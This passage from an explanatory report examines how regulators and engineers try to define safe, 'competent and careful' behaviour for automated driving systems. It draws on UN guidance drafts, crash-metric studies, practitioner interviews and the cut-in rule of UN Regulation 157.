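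The UN's working groups are still drafting guidance on what "competent and careful" means. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage in which the phrase is a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, using a reference driver, rules of behaviour or both, and no approach would be presumed better than the others. A meeting agenda in the GlobalAutoRegs archive lists the final guidance for consideration in March 2027.

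This freedom could affect the verdict. The three reference drivers that Xiao and colleagues tried gave different verdicts on nearly a quarter of the crashes in their main test, so a manufacturer could pick whichever made its system look best. An authority would have to notice this and know enough about driver models to object. The rules for assessment also have gaps. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifying requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

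Metrics will probably be introduced through the monitoring of vehicles already on the road. In October, the European Commission presented a test of possible metrics on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. In random pairs of one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the crash could be identified 88% of the time from distance to the vehicle ahead and 83% of the time from time to collision (TTC). Both metrics help detect trouble, but neither has a set value at which a driver stops being competent and careful.

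### How companies decide that a system is ready

Engineers who test these systems have the same difficulty. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. They asked about the goals and acceptance criteria for each kind of test, and how the companies decided they had tested enough.

The answers included collision avoidance, success rates, coverage of scenarios, certification results and distance driven. One company releases its system in stages, each with a mileage target. One interviewee said that results should be judged against requirements set before testing, which at least prevents a team from changing the requirements after seeing the results. Two interviewees relied partly on engineering experience where the boundary was unclear, and two said that time and resources also limit the amount of testing.

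None of this gave the interviewees a general definition of "safe enough". One interviewee, whose company organises its evidence in a formal safety argument, could break the overall claim into smaller ones but still found the overall claim hard to settle. Song and colleagues note that settling it may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. The interviewees had practical remedies for other problems, such as using road data to add missing scenarios, but they reported no solution that generally works for unclear acceptance criteria.

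Nine interviews are too few to show how common each practice is, and the researchers found seven of the interviewees through their own contacts. But the group included a chief engineer, an engineering manager and system testers, mostly at very large companies. If an accepted definition existed, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

### Exact definitions for narrow situations

Some researchers think testers give up on definitions too easily. Li and colleagues insist that test criteria must leave no room for arbitrary interpretation, and they claim to meet this standard for four classes of simple but critical scenarios. Their safe-path conditions for merges and junctions specify, from a few distances, speeds and braking rates, whether the ego vehicle can wait, go first, or do either. Within those scenarios, a tester can decide whether a choice was safe without a panel of raters.

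The law has exact rules for narrow situations as well. UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, states when a system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in. If the car is slower than the ego vehicle and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

TTC > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35

with speeds in m/s and times in seconds. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second adds about a third of a second. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and the ego vehicle hits it, the system has failed. At 10 metres, this rule does not require it to avoid the crash.

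These examples show that valid driving can be defined when enough is fixed in advance. Li and colleagues assume that the vehicle has no defects, that the road is clearly marked and free of roadworks, and that everyone else obeys the traffic rules. These assumptions remove many of the conflicts between rules and most of the uncertainty about what others will do. The definitions also cover only safety. A vehicle that waits at a junction forever satisfies them, so the tester needs a separate rule for progress and has to decide how long a wait is too long.

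A developer could try to cover ordinary driving with a narrow definition for each kind of situation. This would be worth doing for common and dangerous situations, such as cut-ins and left turns, but situations overlap. Suppose a car cuts in 15 metres ahead of the ego vehicle while a lorry follows 5 metres behind. The cut-in rule requires the ego vehicle to avoid the car, but braking hard enough to do so may cause the lorry to hit the ego vehicle from behind. Steering into the next lane might avoid both, unless a motorcyclist is there. The rule has no term for the lorry or the motorcyclist, and adding them means deciding again whose risk counts and how each will react.
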